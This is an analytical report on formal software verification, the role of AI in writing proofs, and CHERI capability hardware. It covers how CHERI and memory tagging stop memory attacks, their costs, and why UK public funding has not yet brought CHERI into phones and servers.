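For decades, supporters argued that formal methods were the best way to make software trustworthy. Few companies were persuaded, because they could see the cost but had no way to measure the benefit. The National Academies found that the teams at Amazon and Microsoft succeeded by arguing instead that proofs would let them improve critical code faster. For example, an engineer would normally hesitate to speed up Amazon's authorisation engine, because a mistake could expose customers' data. A proof that the new version still meets the specification makes the change much less risky. The verified engine answers requests three times as fast as the old one.

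Both companies also made the verified code easy to accept. Their specialists wrote proofs in unfamiliar languages, but their tools translated the code into readable C or Java, which other engineers could review and debug as usual.

These companies had strong commercial reasons to verify their software. Amazon runs the software itself, so it bears much of the cost when the software fails, and it can spread the cost of a proof over a huge number of uses. A defence contractor is in nearly the opposite position. Cofer describes such companies as having a great need for formal methods but limited resources, trouble recruiting specialists, and tools that don't fit their existing processes. Since the market has supplied proofs where the incentives were good, the remaining case for public money is strongest where companies have little incentive to pay for proofs themselves.

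### What holds adoption back

Experts in software verification are still scarce. In most of the cases that the National Academies studied, the people who specified and verified the software had a doctorate in a related field or were working towards one. Students can almost always earn a computer science degree without learning verification. The National Academies expect better tools to help but doubt that they can make verification accessible to everyone, because it depends on rigorous mathematical thinking.

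Writing a specification can be as complicated as writing the program, and someone also has to describe the hardware around it. One of the seL4 Foundation's abstracts describes how Galois, one of the HACMS companies, verified the driver for a network device in a deployed system. Its engineers had to build their own model of the device from the manufacturer's datasheet. In another abstract, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney, whose group works on the same problem, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. If the datasheet is wrong, a driver that follows it correctly can still fail.

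A proof also needs repair when the code changes. seL4's proofs have grown from 200,000 lines at its release to well over a million, most of them written by hand. When researchers at UNSW Sydney tried to prove that seL4 can block timing channels, their work kept breaking the existing proofs until they changed their approach. More automatic tools reduce the labour but are prone to proof instability, where even renaming a variable can make a proof fail. The specialist company Proofcraft only recently extended seL4's isolation proofs to 64-bit Arm chips, including the feature for hosting a second operating system. The HACMS quadcopter had relied on an earlier version of that feature about ten years before.

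Certification can discourage the effort too. The seL4 Foundation's abstract for a panel on certification describes a deadlock in which companies won't invest in the technology without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require the technology, and regulators won't require it until it matures. June Andronick, who runs both Proofcraft and the foundation, found that the draft European standard for secure operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to run weaker checks, such as scanning the code for memory errors that the proof already excludes. The drafters have accepted her three additions, though the standard is not yet final. Andronick has a commercial interest in the change, but her complaint seems fair. But civil aviation already has guidance on using formal methods as evidence, so missing rules can't explain slow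 adoption everywhere.

American defence contracts are a further obstacle because they mostly describe what a system must do. A contract can require encryption because that is a function, but the National Academies conclude that a system's specification cannot express the absence of exploitable flaws. Contracts can also require security work, but they tend to ask for documents or the use of a scanning tool. A contractor who goes further and proves the code correct may get no reward for it.

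Shull's five levels are an attempt to solve this, since each ends in something a contract can specify and an official can inspect. The National Academies propose a more direct remedy, in which DARPA would pay a group of specialists to join a few military programmes and build the most critical components themselves. This would get round the shortage of experts for those programmes, but it would not give contractors a reason to continue once DARPA stopped paying.

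### What AI changes

AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs. A computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. If a language model writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, whereas a flaw in a program it writes may go unnoticed for years.

By 2026 the INSPECTA team was applying AI to much more than proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's abstracts, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes AI agents that write system models, contracts and code, and then test and verify the result. At set points, people work on the design and check that the agents are proving the right properties. Collins Aerospace (2026) uses language models to write specifications of data formats for parsers, the parts of a program that read outside input. These specifications are easier for people to inspect than the parsers' code.

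None of the abstracts from the 2026 summit, including Hatcliff's, gives a measured saving, but the figures for seL4 suggest how large the effect could be. Fisher and colleagues put the proof at 20 person-years, including work on proof tools, on top of two for writing the kernel. A similar kernel without proofs takes about six. If AI cut the proof work by more than four fifths, to below four person-years, the verified kernel would take less work than the unverified one. Given how quickly AI has improved at writing proofs, this seems achievable. But seL4 is a favourable example, because it is small and its designers planned for verification from the start. Some of the 20 person-years probably also went on deciding what to prove, which is harder to delegate to AI.

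If AI could produce proofs easily, it would remove most of the labour of repair and ease the shortage of experts. But the specification could still be wrong, which seems to have been the problem with the HACMS geofence. If AI also writes the specification, somebody who understands drones as well as logic has to read it carefully enough to notice such a mistake. The model of the hardware could also be wrong despite the proofs.

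Old software would also remain difficult to verify. Formal methods work best on code designed with proofs in mind, so engineers may have to restructure an old program before they can prove anything useful about it. Contracts would still not pay for assurance, although contractors might need less persuading to provide it if the extra cost were small.

AI also makes proofs more valuable, because it makes flaws easier to find, and a proof rules out whole classes of flaws however hard an attacker searches. In the same collection, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, recalls that AI code analysis was an annoyance in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026.

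### How much of this HACMS caused

HACMS reached users, and verified software is in ordinary products, but these are mostly different technologies with different users. There is a strong case that the American military's use of verified software depended on DARPA, which paid for the whole sequence from the quadcopter to the Reaper when contractors had little reason to start by themselves. The case is weak for the verified code that most people use, because Amazon and Microsoft had their own reasons to invest, and iFACTS and CompCert are older than the programme.

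seL4 is somewhere in between. Its proof owes nothing to HACMS, but the seL4 Foundation calls the programme a major milestone in the kernel's growth, and a kernel that had survived a red team was surely easier to recommend. Two of the three industrial users that the National Academies name, Boeing and Collins Aerospace, took part in HACMS. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre started looking at seL4 in 2016, a year after the red team failed to break out of the camera compartment, and has since worked on products that use it. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that HACMS was the reason.

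Other kinds of public research deserve more of the credit for civilian use of verified software. French, Australian and British institutions developed much of the underlying technology years before anyone could build a product from it, and companies adopted it when they had a problem it could solve.

There is almost no evidence on whether verified software reduces harm from attacks. The National Academies write that nobody has ever found a bug in the verified parts of CompCert, but that doesn't show that verification has prevented attacks. No public data show whether military systems with verified components suffer fewer break-ins. So few of these systems are known to be in service that even a large benefit to each would do little to reduce the total harm.

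## How does CHERI hardware stop memory attacks, and how well?

Unlike formal verification, CHERI protects C and C++ code without requiring proofs about it. It reliably stops a program from writing past the end of an array, and with extra software it can also protect freed memory. It does not stop some kinds of memory error, and the full protection slowed programs considerably on the first fast chip.

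### What a capability contains

An ordinary 64-bit processor lets a program use any number as a pointer. CHERI replaces the pointer with a 128-bit capability, in which 64 bits hold the address and the rest describe what the program may do with it. An additional bit, the tag, is stored where no program can write to it directly. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes the parts listed below. The last column gives their values for `name`, the eight-byte array from the background section, if it starts at address 1000.

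| Part | Purpose | Value for `name` |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The place the pointer leads to | 1000 |
| Bounds | The stretch of memory the program may use | 1000 up to, but not including, 1008 |
| Permissions | Whether the program may read, write or execute there | Read and write |
| Object type | Whether the capability is sealed, meaning locked against use | Not sealed |
| Tag | Whether the capability is genuine | 1 |

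Storing both bounds in full would take another 128 bits and make every pointer four times its normal size. CHERI saves space by storing the bounds relative to the address. This works because a pointer usually lies inside its object, so the address and the two bounds have most of their digits in common. The bounds are exact for small objects but rounded for large ones, so the software that allocates memory has to leave padding around large objects.

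The central rule is that software can reduce a capability's rights but never enlarge them. When the computer starts, the processor gives the first program capabilities for all of memory. That program passes narrower ones to the operating system, which passes still narrower ones to applications. If a program tries to widen a capability, or overwrites part of one with ordinary data, the processor sets the tag to 0 and will not use the capability again. An attacker could send all 128 bits of a valid capability over the network, but they would arrive as data, without the tag.

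### The twelve-byte copy on a CHERI processor

Let a capability have lower bound b and upper bound t. The processor lets a program write s bytes at address a only if the tag is 1, the capability is unsealed and permits writing, and

b ≤ a and a + s ≤ t

In the example, b is 1000 and t is 1008, so the attacker's last four bytes never reach memory. If the program copies one byte at a time, the first eight writes succeed. The ninth has a = 1008 and s = 1, and their sum, 1009, is above t, so the processor raises an exception and the operating system normally ends the program. A faster routine that copies eight bytes and then four causes the exception on its second write, because 1008 + 4 is 1012.

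CHERI also protects the usual targets of such an attack. A return address is a capability, so if an attacker found some other way to overwrite it with data, the write would clear its tag and the processor would not jump there.

If `name` and the administrator flag are fields of one structure, however, the default bounds may cover the whole structure, and the overflow could then change the flag without a trap. Joly and Amar, two Microsoft engineers, note in their 2021 talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that catching this takes a special compiler setting. The setting is optional because it can break the common C technique of working out where a structure begins from the address of one of its fields.

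### Freed memory

Bounds do not help with use-after-free errors, because a pointer to freed memory still has valid bounds. Software therefore has to prevent these errors, but CHERI's tags make this much easier because they mark every genuine pointer in memory. On an ordinary computer, software cannot reliably distinguish a pointer from a number that looks like one.

When a program frees an object, the allocator puts the memory in quarantine instead of reusing it. A periodic sweep finds every capability in memory that points into the quarantine and disables it. Only then can the allocator reuse the memory. Until the sweep, an old pointer may still work, but it reaches the old object, never a new one an attacker has put in its place.

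A simple sweep would freeze the program for several seconds at a time, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022). Later versions skip memory pages that contain no capabilities and do most of the sweeping while the program runs. Sweeps don't cover the stack, where functions keep their local variables, because programs reuse that memory too often for sweeps to keep up.

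### Cheap compartments

Operating systems usually isolate code by running it in separate processes. Creating processes and switching between them takes a lot of computing resources, so even a web browser normally has only a few kinds of process. Under CHERI, a compartment is the memory that a piece of code can reach through its capabilities. Creating one can take as little work as allocating a block of memory.

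For example, a browser could give its image decoder one capability for the compressed picture and another for the memory where the finished picture should go. A flaw in the decoder could then spoil the picture but not reveal the user's passwords. To start the decoder, the browser uses a pair of sealed capabilities, one for the decoder's code and one for its data. The browser cannot read or change anything through them, but a special instruction unseals both and jumps to a fixed entry point in the decoder.

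The compartments on the HACMS helicopter separated whole programs or virtual machines, while CHERI can separate parts of a single program. But somebody has to decide where to divide the program, and mistakes are easy. If a program adds one item to a list that a compartment can read, it may also expose everything the item points to. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, by Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, says that small studies found significant benefits, but that it is an open question whether the approach works for large commercial software. All six writers work for Arm or Cambridge, which helped develop CHERI, so they had little reason to understate its promise.

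### From DARPA's CRASH programme to Morello

Computer scientists had built machines with capabilities decades before CHERI, but the idea had little influence after the 1990s. DARPA revived it through CRASH, a programme to rethink hardware and software from scratch. SRI International's joint project with Cambridge ran from September 2010 to September 2019, according to the contract's final report, *CRASH-WORTHY TRUSTWORTHY SYSTEMS R&D (CTSRD)* (2020). Two other DARPA programmes, MRC and SSITH, paid for related work, and Google, Arm, and British and European research funds contributed smaller sums.

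The researchers added capabilities to existing processor designs and to C, so that old programs would need few changes. By 2011 they had a simple version running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for experiments. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, began to collaborate in 2014, and the researchers spent the last years of the contract mainly on transferring the technology to Arm. DARPA had paid for four years of work before a major chip designer joined, so the industry probably would not have developed CHERI by itself at that time.

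In the contract's final week the partners announced Morello, an experimental Arm processor that the British government helped to fund. The first boards reached industrial partners in January 2022. Morello's four cores run at 2.5 GHz and are based on the Neoverse N1, a design that cloud companies already used. The most advanced earlier prototype ran at 50 MHz and was about as sophisticated as a processor from the mid-1990s. Arm made only a small number of boards, and about 450 had gone to some 50 institutions when Grisenthwaite and colleagues wrote. The CHERI additions took up less than 6% of the area of the cores and their caches, which seems modest.

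### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

Microsoft's security staff reviewed all the memory errors reported to the company in 2019 and judged which ones CHERI would have made harmless. They estimated the share at two thirds or more, but only if CHERI was combined with other defences (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*).

Those other defences matter a great deal. Gülmez, Englund and colleagues (2024), in *Mon CHÉRI*, break the figure down as follows:

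| Protection | Share of the 2019 flaws stopped |
|---|---|
| CHERI in its default form | 31% |
| Protection against the use of uninitialised memory | 12% more |
| Partial protection of freed memory | 24% more |

Uninitialised memory is memory that a program reads before writing to it, so it may still hold old secrets. CHERI does not prevent this, but compilers and allocators can, by filling memory with zeros first. The first two rows add up to 43%, the share that the Microsoft Security Response Center gives for CHERI with existing defences but without protection for freed memory. All three rows add up to 67%. If memory errors are about 70% of Microsoft's flaws, as the company estimates, the full set of protections would have stopped slightly under half of all its flaws.

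The review was done on paper, and Microsoft was a partner in Morello. But the reviewers also tried to break CHERI, and they wrote working exploits for a browser engine on an emulated CHERI machine. They concluded that CHERI works very well against out-of-bounds errors but needs more help against other memory errors. In a separate exercise, DARPA paid a crowd of outside hackers to attack a CHERI system, and they found two vulnerabilities in its trusted software, according to *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024).

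### Adapting six million lines of code

Programs need recompiling for CHERI, and some also need code changes because they treat pointers as ordinary numbers. In 2021 a company founded by two of CHERI's developers measured how much work this took for part of a Linux-style desktop, including its windows, graphics libraries and applications. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the team changed roughly 1,600 of six million lines (0.026%) in three staff-months.

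This is very little, and rewriting the same software in another language would take far longer. But desktop applications are a favourable case. The kernel of the FreeBSD operating system needed changes to 1.4% of its lines, more than fifty times the share for the desktop applications, because a kernel manages memory directly. The team could also check the changed applications only by running the existing tests and trying them out.

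By late 2023, about 10,000 software packages had been compiled for Morello with memory safety. Watson and colleagues admit that the quality varied, and that for some packages they knew only that the code compiled. The main exceptions were Firefox, Chromium and the programs that run Java and JavaScript, which generate new code as they run and handle pointers in unusual ways. These could still run on Morello as ordinary Arm programs, without memory safety. This was a serious gap because browsers are common targets.

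The desktop study also reviewed five years of security advisories and judged that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with Microsoft's, because it includes flaws other than memory errors that compartments might have contained. The team had designed those compartments only on a whiteboard. The share was about 90% for the basic window system but only 43% for the KDE desktop environment, where more of the flaws were logic errors.

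### How much slower programs run

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, compared protected and unprotected versions of seven standard test programs, including a file compressor and a Go player. They ran them on FPGA copies of Morello, which let them change the design and measure the effect of each change:

| Version | Average slowdown |
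|---|---|
| Morello as manufactured | 28.0% |
| With code that avoids delays at jumps | 15.0% |
| Also without a delay when storing capabilities | 7.4% |
| Also with a longer queue for writes | 5.7% |
| Estimate for an optimised design | 1.8% to 3.0% |

Most of the slowdown came from shortcuts that Arm took to finish the design in a year. For instance, a modern processor predicts where a program will jump next and starts work there early. Morello can't predict the bounds that go with the new location, so it sometimes has to wait for them. If the final estimate is right, the prototype accounts for about nine tenths of the 28% slowdown. The rest comes from larger pointers and would remain in later designs.

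The estimate is plausible but probably a little low. The researchers obtained it by running ordinary code with pointers padded to 128 bits and no capability checks, and some pointers that a real CHERI program would store at 128 bits stayed at 64. Even the measured 5.7% came from code with weaker protection for jumps. Programs that use many pointers can also do worse than average. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), which tested Morello for databases, notes that doubling pointer size halves the number of pointers that fit in the processor's fast cache.

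More importantly, CTSRD-CHERI's *Baseline and comparison framework* records that protection for freed memory was switched off, so the measurements left out its overhead. Two newer studies measured this overhead on FPGA processors. *PICASSO* (2026) puts it at about 11% for the sweeping method in current use and 5% for its own design. *CHERI-D* (2026), which labels each object with an identity number, reports averages of 13.3% for the current method, 5.8% for PICASSO and 1.6% for its own design. CHERI-D's advantage almost disappeared on the SQLite database, where its overhead was 6%, against 7% for the current method.

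Combining these figures with the estimate for an optimised chip gives a total slowdown of roughly 13 to 17% with the current method and 3 to 5% with CHERI-D. These totals are crude because the processors and test programs differed. The Microsoft Security Response Center observes that security technologies rarely spread if they slow programs by more than 5%, and almost never if they slow them by more than 10%. CHERI's bounds checks alone would probably meet that standard on a mature chip, but the complete protection assumed in Microsoft's two-thirds figure may require a newer method like CHERI-D.

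### What the proofs cover

A mistake in a processor's design is often impossible to repair after manufacture, so researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh applied formal verification to Morello's instruction set, the precise description of what each instruction does. Let R(x) be the set of capabilities that software can reach or create when the machine is in state x. The theorem is that if any program takes the machine from state x to state y, without passing control to another compartment or the operating system, then

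R(y) ⊆ R(x)

A program cannot gain rights by any sequence of instructions. The researchers proved this by showing that every instruction produces only capabilities it could legitimately derive from its inputs, and that every memory access requires a suitable capability.

The description of Morello was 62,000 lines long. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that the main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. The proof uncovered three flaws that would have broken the rule, and Arm fixed them before making the chip.

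The theorem applies to the instruction set, not to the physical chip, which might not implement it correctly. Like the seL4 theorems, it does not cover timing channels. It also can't guarantee that software uses capabilities well. If an allocator gives a program a capability for far more memory than it asked for, the processor will enforce those bounds even though they are too wide.

### What CHERI does not stop

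CHERI does not stop type confusion, where a program treats one kind of object as another. The processor can tell a pointer from a number, but not a pointer to a customer record from a pointer to a picture. Type confusion made up 14% of Microsoft's memory errors in 2019, according to Gülmez and colleagues. CHERI also does not stop use-after-free errors on the stack. Joly and Amar add that all such errors are much harder to exploit on CHERI, because the attacker can't invent pointers and must use those already in memory.

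CHERI does not stop logic errors. An email program can fail to encrypt a message even when every pointer it uses is valid. Command injection, which ranked first among the exploited weaknesses in MITRE's list, can also occur with valid pointers. Compartments can limit the damage from such flaws, but only if someone has built them.

Even when CHERI catches a memory error, the program usually crashes. Attempts to recover from such errors have caused so many vulnerabilities that the Microsoft Security Response Center thinks the only safe response is probably to shut down the affected component. An attacker who could once have taken over a server can therefore still knock it offline, perhaps repeatedly. This trade-off suits a laptop full of private documents better than it suits flight controls. Compartments also help here, because the system can restart a failed image decoder and leave everything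 else running. A memory-safe language has an advantage because its compiler rejects some of these errors before the program runs.

### Memory tagging, the cheaper alternative

Arm also offers a simpler protection called the Memory Tagging Extension. It gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 colours and stores the same colour in unused bits of any pointer to that block. If the colours differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. Pointers keep their normal size, and nearly all existing programs run without recompiling.

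The disadvantage is that a wrong pointer may happen to have the right colour. If the colours are random, the chance is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (15/16)ᵏ

which passes one half at the eleventh attempt. Each failure may crash the program and alert its owner, so tagging is still useful against an attacker who needs to stay hidden, and it is very good at finding bugs during testing. It can also catch every overflow that runs straight from one object into the next, provided the allocator always gives neighbours different colours. But an attacker who discovers the right colour, for example by reading an existing pointer, can forge a pointer that the processor accepts. CHERI has no such secret to discover.

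Another difference is that tagging does not detect the overflow in the twelve-byte copy if `name` starts at the beginning of a 16-byte block, because all twelve bytes fall inside that block. The overflow is harmless if the rest of the block after `name` is empty padding, but not if it holds the administrator flag.

Tagging has one advantage over CHERI's sweeps in that an allocator can change the colour of memory as soon as the program frees it. Microsoft's engineers therefore suggested combining the two, using capabilities to prevent forgery and colours to catch old pointers immediately. But a phone maker that wants some protection for its existing software can use tagging alone, without anyone having to recompile their programs.

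## Why has CHERI not reached phones and servers?

CHERI has not reached phones and servers because the few companies that could put it there have not had enough reason to. The British government paid for a fast prototype and hoped that Arm would then build CHERI into its ordinary processor designs. The prototype worked, but Arm did not follow it with a product. In 2026 the CHERI chips closest to the market are microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside devices such as sensors and factory equipment.

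### The plan for Arm

The government announced its programme, Digital Security by Design, in January 2019, with £70 million of public money and at least £117 million expected from industry. The consultancy RSM describes the intended route to market in the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which it wrote for UK Research and Innovation, the public agency that ran the programme. Arm would first build a prototype, which became the Morello board, and then add CHERI to a reference design, a standard processor design that other companies license for their own chips. If Windows, Android or one of Apple's operating systems then supported the design, CHERI would gain an enormous market.

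This plan was attractive because only a handful of companies had to agree. But if Arm or its biggest customers refused, success everywhere else could not make up for it.

About half of the money, £37.5 million, went to the Arm-led project that built Morello. Competitions to develop software for the board received £8.2 million, and the rest paid for academic research, industry trials, social science and a scheme that gave small businesses access to boards. The split looks too heavily weighted towards hardware, since software later turned out to be a main obstacle, but programmers could not do much until the first boards reached them in 2022.

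### What the evaluation found

| Measure | Target | Result by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private co-investment | £117 million | £238 million |
| Research money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Companies that judged the board favourably | 200 | Almost certainly missed |
| Private research spending on CHERI products by 2027 | £800 million | £429 million, if companies spend what they forecast |
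| Effect on cyber attacks | A reduction | None yet, because no products were in use |

The programme easily beat its targets for money and jobs but did much worse on the measures closest to actual use. RSM called it a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs, which is fair because Arm delivered a working board despite a pandemic and a global chip shortage, and researchers verified its design. But the programme had not achieved its larger ambition of changing the hardware that the whole economy runs on.

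Some of the favourable results are also weaker than they look. UKRI reports that 80% of survey respondents saw potential in Morello for their future products, but the survey had only 14 respondents, six of them businesses. The report puts the economic value of the 405 jobs at £29.6 million, which RSM calculated by multiplying the number of jobs by the average output per worker at very small security firms. RSM admits it is unclear how many of the jobs were additional. If an engineer left another technology company to work on CHERI, that would presumably count as a new job even though the economy gained none.

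RSM was not always critical enough about the technology either. In its report, RSM says in one place that CHERI can mitigate 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities and in another that it can mitigate 100%. When Microsoft reviewed its own flaws, as described in the previous section, it put the figure at about two thirds, even with extra protections that Morello does not provide by itself.

### Where the £238 million came from

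Co-investment is money that companies spend alongside a public programme. Ministers like to quote it because it seems to show that each pound from the taxpayer attracted several more. UKRI sorted the £238 million into three kinds:

| Kind | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | £132 million | Companies' own research in related areas, which UKRI considers the programme to have prompted |
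| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on the funded projects, mostly by Arm on Morello |
| Pledged | £4.4 million | The companies' agreed share of the cost of funded projects |

The aligned money is weak evidence that the programme led companies to spend more, because the definition of "aligned" assumes that it did. Spending counts as aligned if the programme "catalysed" it, but nobody can observe what Microsoft, Google or Amazon would have spent otherwise. For example, the total includes Microsoft's work on a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, which RSM elsewhere praises as independent research that Microsoft did without the programme's funding. The programme may well have encouraged Microsoft, but Microsoft also had good reasons of its own to be interested, since it sells an operating system full of C and C++.

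UKRI also counted generously. To value the work of people who received Morello boards, it multiplied a typical developer's pay by 540 staff-months and added up to £2.8 million to the aligned total. Part of that total came from foreign recipients whose details are not public, and UKRI presumed this money was private. But some companies did not disclose their spending, so the true total could be higher.

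Arm's spending on Morello is much better evidence, because it paid for a specific board that probably would not exist without the programme. Even so, Arm might otherwise have had some of the same engineers work on other security features.

Evaluators can sometimes deal with this problem by comparing companies that received grants with similar ones that did not. RSM and UKRI decided at the outset that this was impossible, since the programme funded few projects and nobody else was doing anything comparable. RSM relied instead on documents and interviews. Of the 25 people it interviewed for the final report, 21 had received awards from the programme. They were well informed but had an interest in the programme's success.

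There is therefore mainly historical evidence that the programme led to work and investment that would not have happened without it. This evidence is fairly good for the prototype, since no company had offered to build a fast CHERI processor at its own expense. It is much weaker for the co-investment total, which also counts spending that happened at the same time but that the programme did not cause.

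### Why Arm held back

The evaluation concludes that the Arm route is unlikely in the medium term. UKRI calls the work of updating phone software "prohibitive", and nobody would do it without demand from a major supplier of mobile devices or software. CHERI also has to compete for space on the chip and for Arm designers' time. RSM's interviewees said that Arm had postponed CHERI in its plans. Arm replied that it is still interested and is designing its own compartment technology to be compatible with CHERI's.

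"Prohibitive" is a surprising word, given how little code had to change in the earlier desktop study. That team adapted six million lines in three staff-months. At that rate, 100 million lines would take 50 staff-months, or about four years of one programmer's time, which is a small amount for Google or Apple. So editing the code cannot be the main obstacle for ordinary applications.

Most of the expense probably lies outside the work the desktop team did. Kernels and browsers are much harder to adapt, and a phone maker would have to test the result more thoroughly than that team did. Thousands of other companies would have to recompile their apps for CHERI to protect them, and most buyers would never notice the feature.

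DSIT's 2024 study, also by RSM, reached a similar conclusion about phones. Phone chips are already crowded with features and carefully tuned to save power, and designing a new one is slow and expensive. The study names Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft as the key companies and reports that all four know about CHERI. Since they have still not taken it up for phones, more publicity would not help much there.

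Cloud companies already used the processor design that Arm based Morello on, but they rent their servers to customers who bring their own software, and they cannot recompile that software for CHERI. Old programs could run on a CHERI server without memory safety, but then the company would have paid for protection that its customers were not using. Full protection also slows programs down. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a company with a data centre full of busy servers would need about 13 to 17% more of them to do the same work. Newer methods such as CHERI-D would make the decision to adopt CHERI much easier, but nobody has built them into a fast chip.

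### Fifteen defence teams try Morello

The best evidence on what adopting CHERI is like comes from a British military trial. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Fifteen teams from companies and universities received Morello boards and had up to 12 months to adapt software of their choice. Their projects included drone flight controls, a smart camera, vehicle monitoring and an operating system kernel. Defence should suit CHERI because defence software is often in C or C++, stays in service for decades and is hard to rewrite.

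Changing the code was usually the easy part. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten to set up the tools. But Faily found six kinds of blocker, which slowed the teams down and in many cases forced them to attempt less than they had agreed:

| Blocker | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | One team needed two common Python packages that nobody had adapted to its operating system |
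| Scarce knowledge | Teams could not find adequate instructions for building compartments |
| Missing tools | A debugger could not connect crashes inside a compartment to the source code, so a team fell back on printing messages |
| Performance | A popular program for communication between computers sometimes lost 35% of its throughput |
| Unstable platform | Boards reset themselves and took unpredictable times to start |
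| Technical debt | A build tool worked out the type of computer from the size of its pointers, and CHERI's 128-bit pointers confused it |

The last example shows why the number of changed lines is a poor measure of effort. The fix may take one line, but a programmer first has to discover that an old tool relies on an assumption that CHERI breaks, and that could take a week.

Most of these problems would shrink with time and money. Morello was an experimental board, only one team had extensive experience with CHERI, and documentation tends to improve once more people use a product. Performance is harder to judge, because the teams could not tell whether CHERI, the board or their own mistakes had caused the delays. In defence, certification may be the hardest problem to solve, because aircraft software needs evidence of how its makers designed and tested every part, and the open-source programs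 around CHERI mostly lack it.

Faily also warns that CHERI can introduce new weaknesses. Its compilers default to less secure settings so that old code keeps working, and a program can leak information between compartments if its author divides it badly. He suggests making the strict settings standard, even though this would increase the cost of adoption. That would be sensible for weapons, but it would weaken the main commercial argument for CHERI, that old code needs hardly any changes.

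The study has limits. Only Faily analysed the teams' written reports, and he did not collect comparable figures on cost or speed. Few teams tested security in any depth, so the trial provides little evidence of how much safer their software became. It also had no group that rewrote the same programs in Rust, which might have been far harder.

The trial did turn up an unexpected use for CHERI in software testing. Teams found that Morello exposed memory errors their usual tools had missed, and one argued that programmers should test code on a CHERI board even if the finished product will run on an ordinary chip. This would improve software without requiring phone makers to change their processors, but it would create very little demand for CHERI chips, since a company needs only a few boards for testing.

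### How Apple shipped memory tagging

In September 2025 Apple introduced phones with Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection that is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system programs. It uses an improved form of Arm's memory tagging, a less demanding technique than CHERI that matches "colours" on pointers and memory. Apple combined tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart and with measures to stop attackers from learning the colours. The protection is weaker than CHERI in principle because it depends on keeping the colours secret, but Apple put it in every new iPhone that autumn, when CHERI had no product.

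Apple could do this because it designs the phone, the processor and the operating system, which avoids the deadlock between chip makers and programmers. It also had a commercial motive, since it sells its phones partly on security and makers of expensive spyware target its customers. Google's Pixel phones had supported tagging since 2023, but users had to switch it on. Most other Android phones combine a chip from one company with software from another, so no single company can decide for all of them.

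The technology mattered just as much because memory tagging, unlike CHERI, rarely requires anyone to recompile software. Apple could therefore protect its own programs first and let everyone else's apps run as before.

Apple's choice of tagging is evidence against the usual explanation of CHERI's slow progress, which is that hardware and software companies struggle to coordinate. Apple controls both its hardware and its software and has moved its Macs to a different kind of processor three times, so it should have been the ideal first customer if coordination were the main problem. It knew about CHERI but chose tagging, apparently because it judged that CHERI's stronger protection was not yet worth the extra cost. A government cannot change that judgement by bringing hardware and software companies together. Tagging also makes CHERI harder to sell for phones, because CHERI now has to improve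 on phones that already stop many memory attacks.

Apple may still change its mind about CHERI. The *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), published by the CHERI Alliance, the trade association that promotes the technology, lists Apple among the organisations making important contributions to CHERI.

### The turn to microcontrollers

Microcontrollers avoid many of these difficulties. DSIT's 2024 study points out that they are simpler and cheaper to design than phone chips, and that many products that use them don't have much existing software. A company that makes an industrial sensor may control all the code on it and can recompile everything at once. If the sensor stays in service for 15 years, the savings from avoiding a few urgent patches could cover the cost of a slightly more expensive chip.

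In September 2022 Microsoft announced CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that companies can use without a licence from Arm. The British programme then paid lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer in Cambridge, to make test boards for it. One of these boards, Sonata, costs about £340, so many more people could afford to experiment with it than with Morello. The programme deserves credit for changing direction, because CHERI would otherwise have had no obvious route to market once Arm lost interest.

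The ICENI chip from SCI Semiconductor, a start-up in Sheffield, builds on the Sonata design, according to Design & Reuse's *lowRISC and SCI Semiconductor Partner to Create First CHERIoT Commercial Tapeout* (2024). The first ICENI chips came back from the factory in March 2026, a co-founder announced on the CHERIoT website. They run at up to 250 MHz, a tenth of Morello's clock speed, but include hardware support for protecting freed memory, which Morello lacked. UKRI had expected three companies to release CHERI processors in 2025, so even the easier route has taken longer than planned.

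One of those three, Codasip, developed its first CHERI processor without the programme's money after a customer prompted it to, which is some evidence of real demand. But Codasip announced the processor in October 2023, and nobody could buy it when RSM finished its evaluation in mid-2025.

Codasip and the Cambridge researchers have also worked on a common RISC-V standard for CHERI. Without one, each company's chip may need its own compilers and operating systems, which would bring back the deadlock on a smaller scale. In early 2026, the CHERI Alliance still listed incomplete standardisation among the main barriers.

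### Who is paying for CHERI chips

The British government has kept spending since the programme ended. In May, DSIT's policy paper *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) promised up to £3 million for chip companies and up to £1.5 million for a project to find the first customers. By November, almost £15 million had gone to SCI Semiconductor, lowRISC and the chip maker EnSilica, and £6.1 million to five software projects, according to SecurityBrief UK's *UK invests GBP £21 million to embed CHERI hardware security in tech* (2025).

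The minister responsible justified this by saying that CHERI could stop up to 70% of the most common cyber attacks. That is wrong, because the 70% figure is memory errors' share of reported flaws, and their share of attacks is much smaller.

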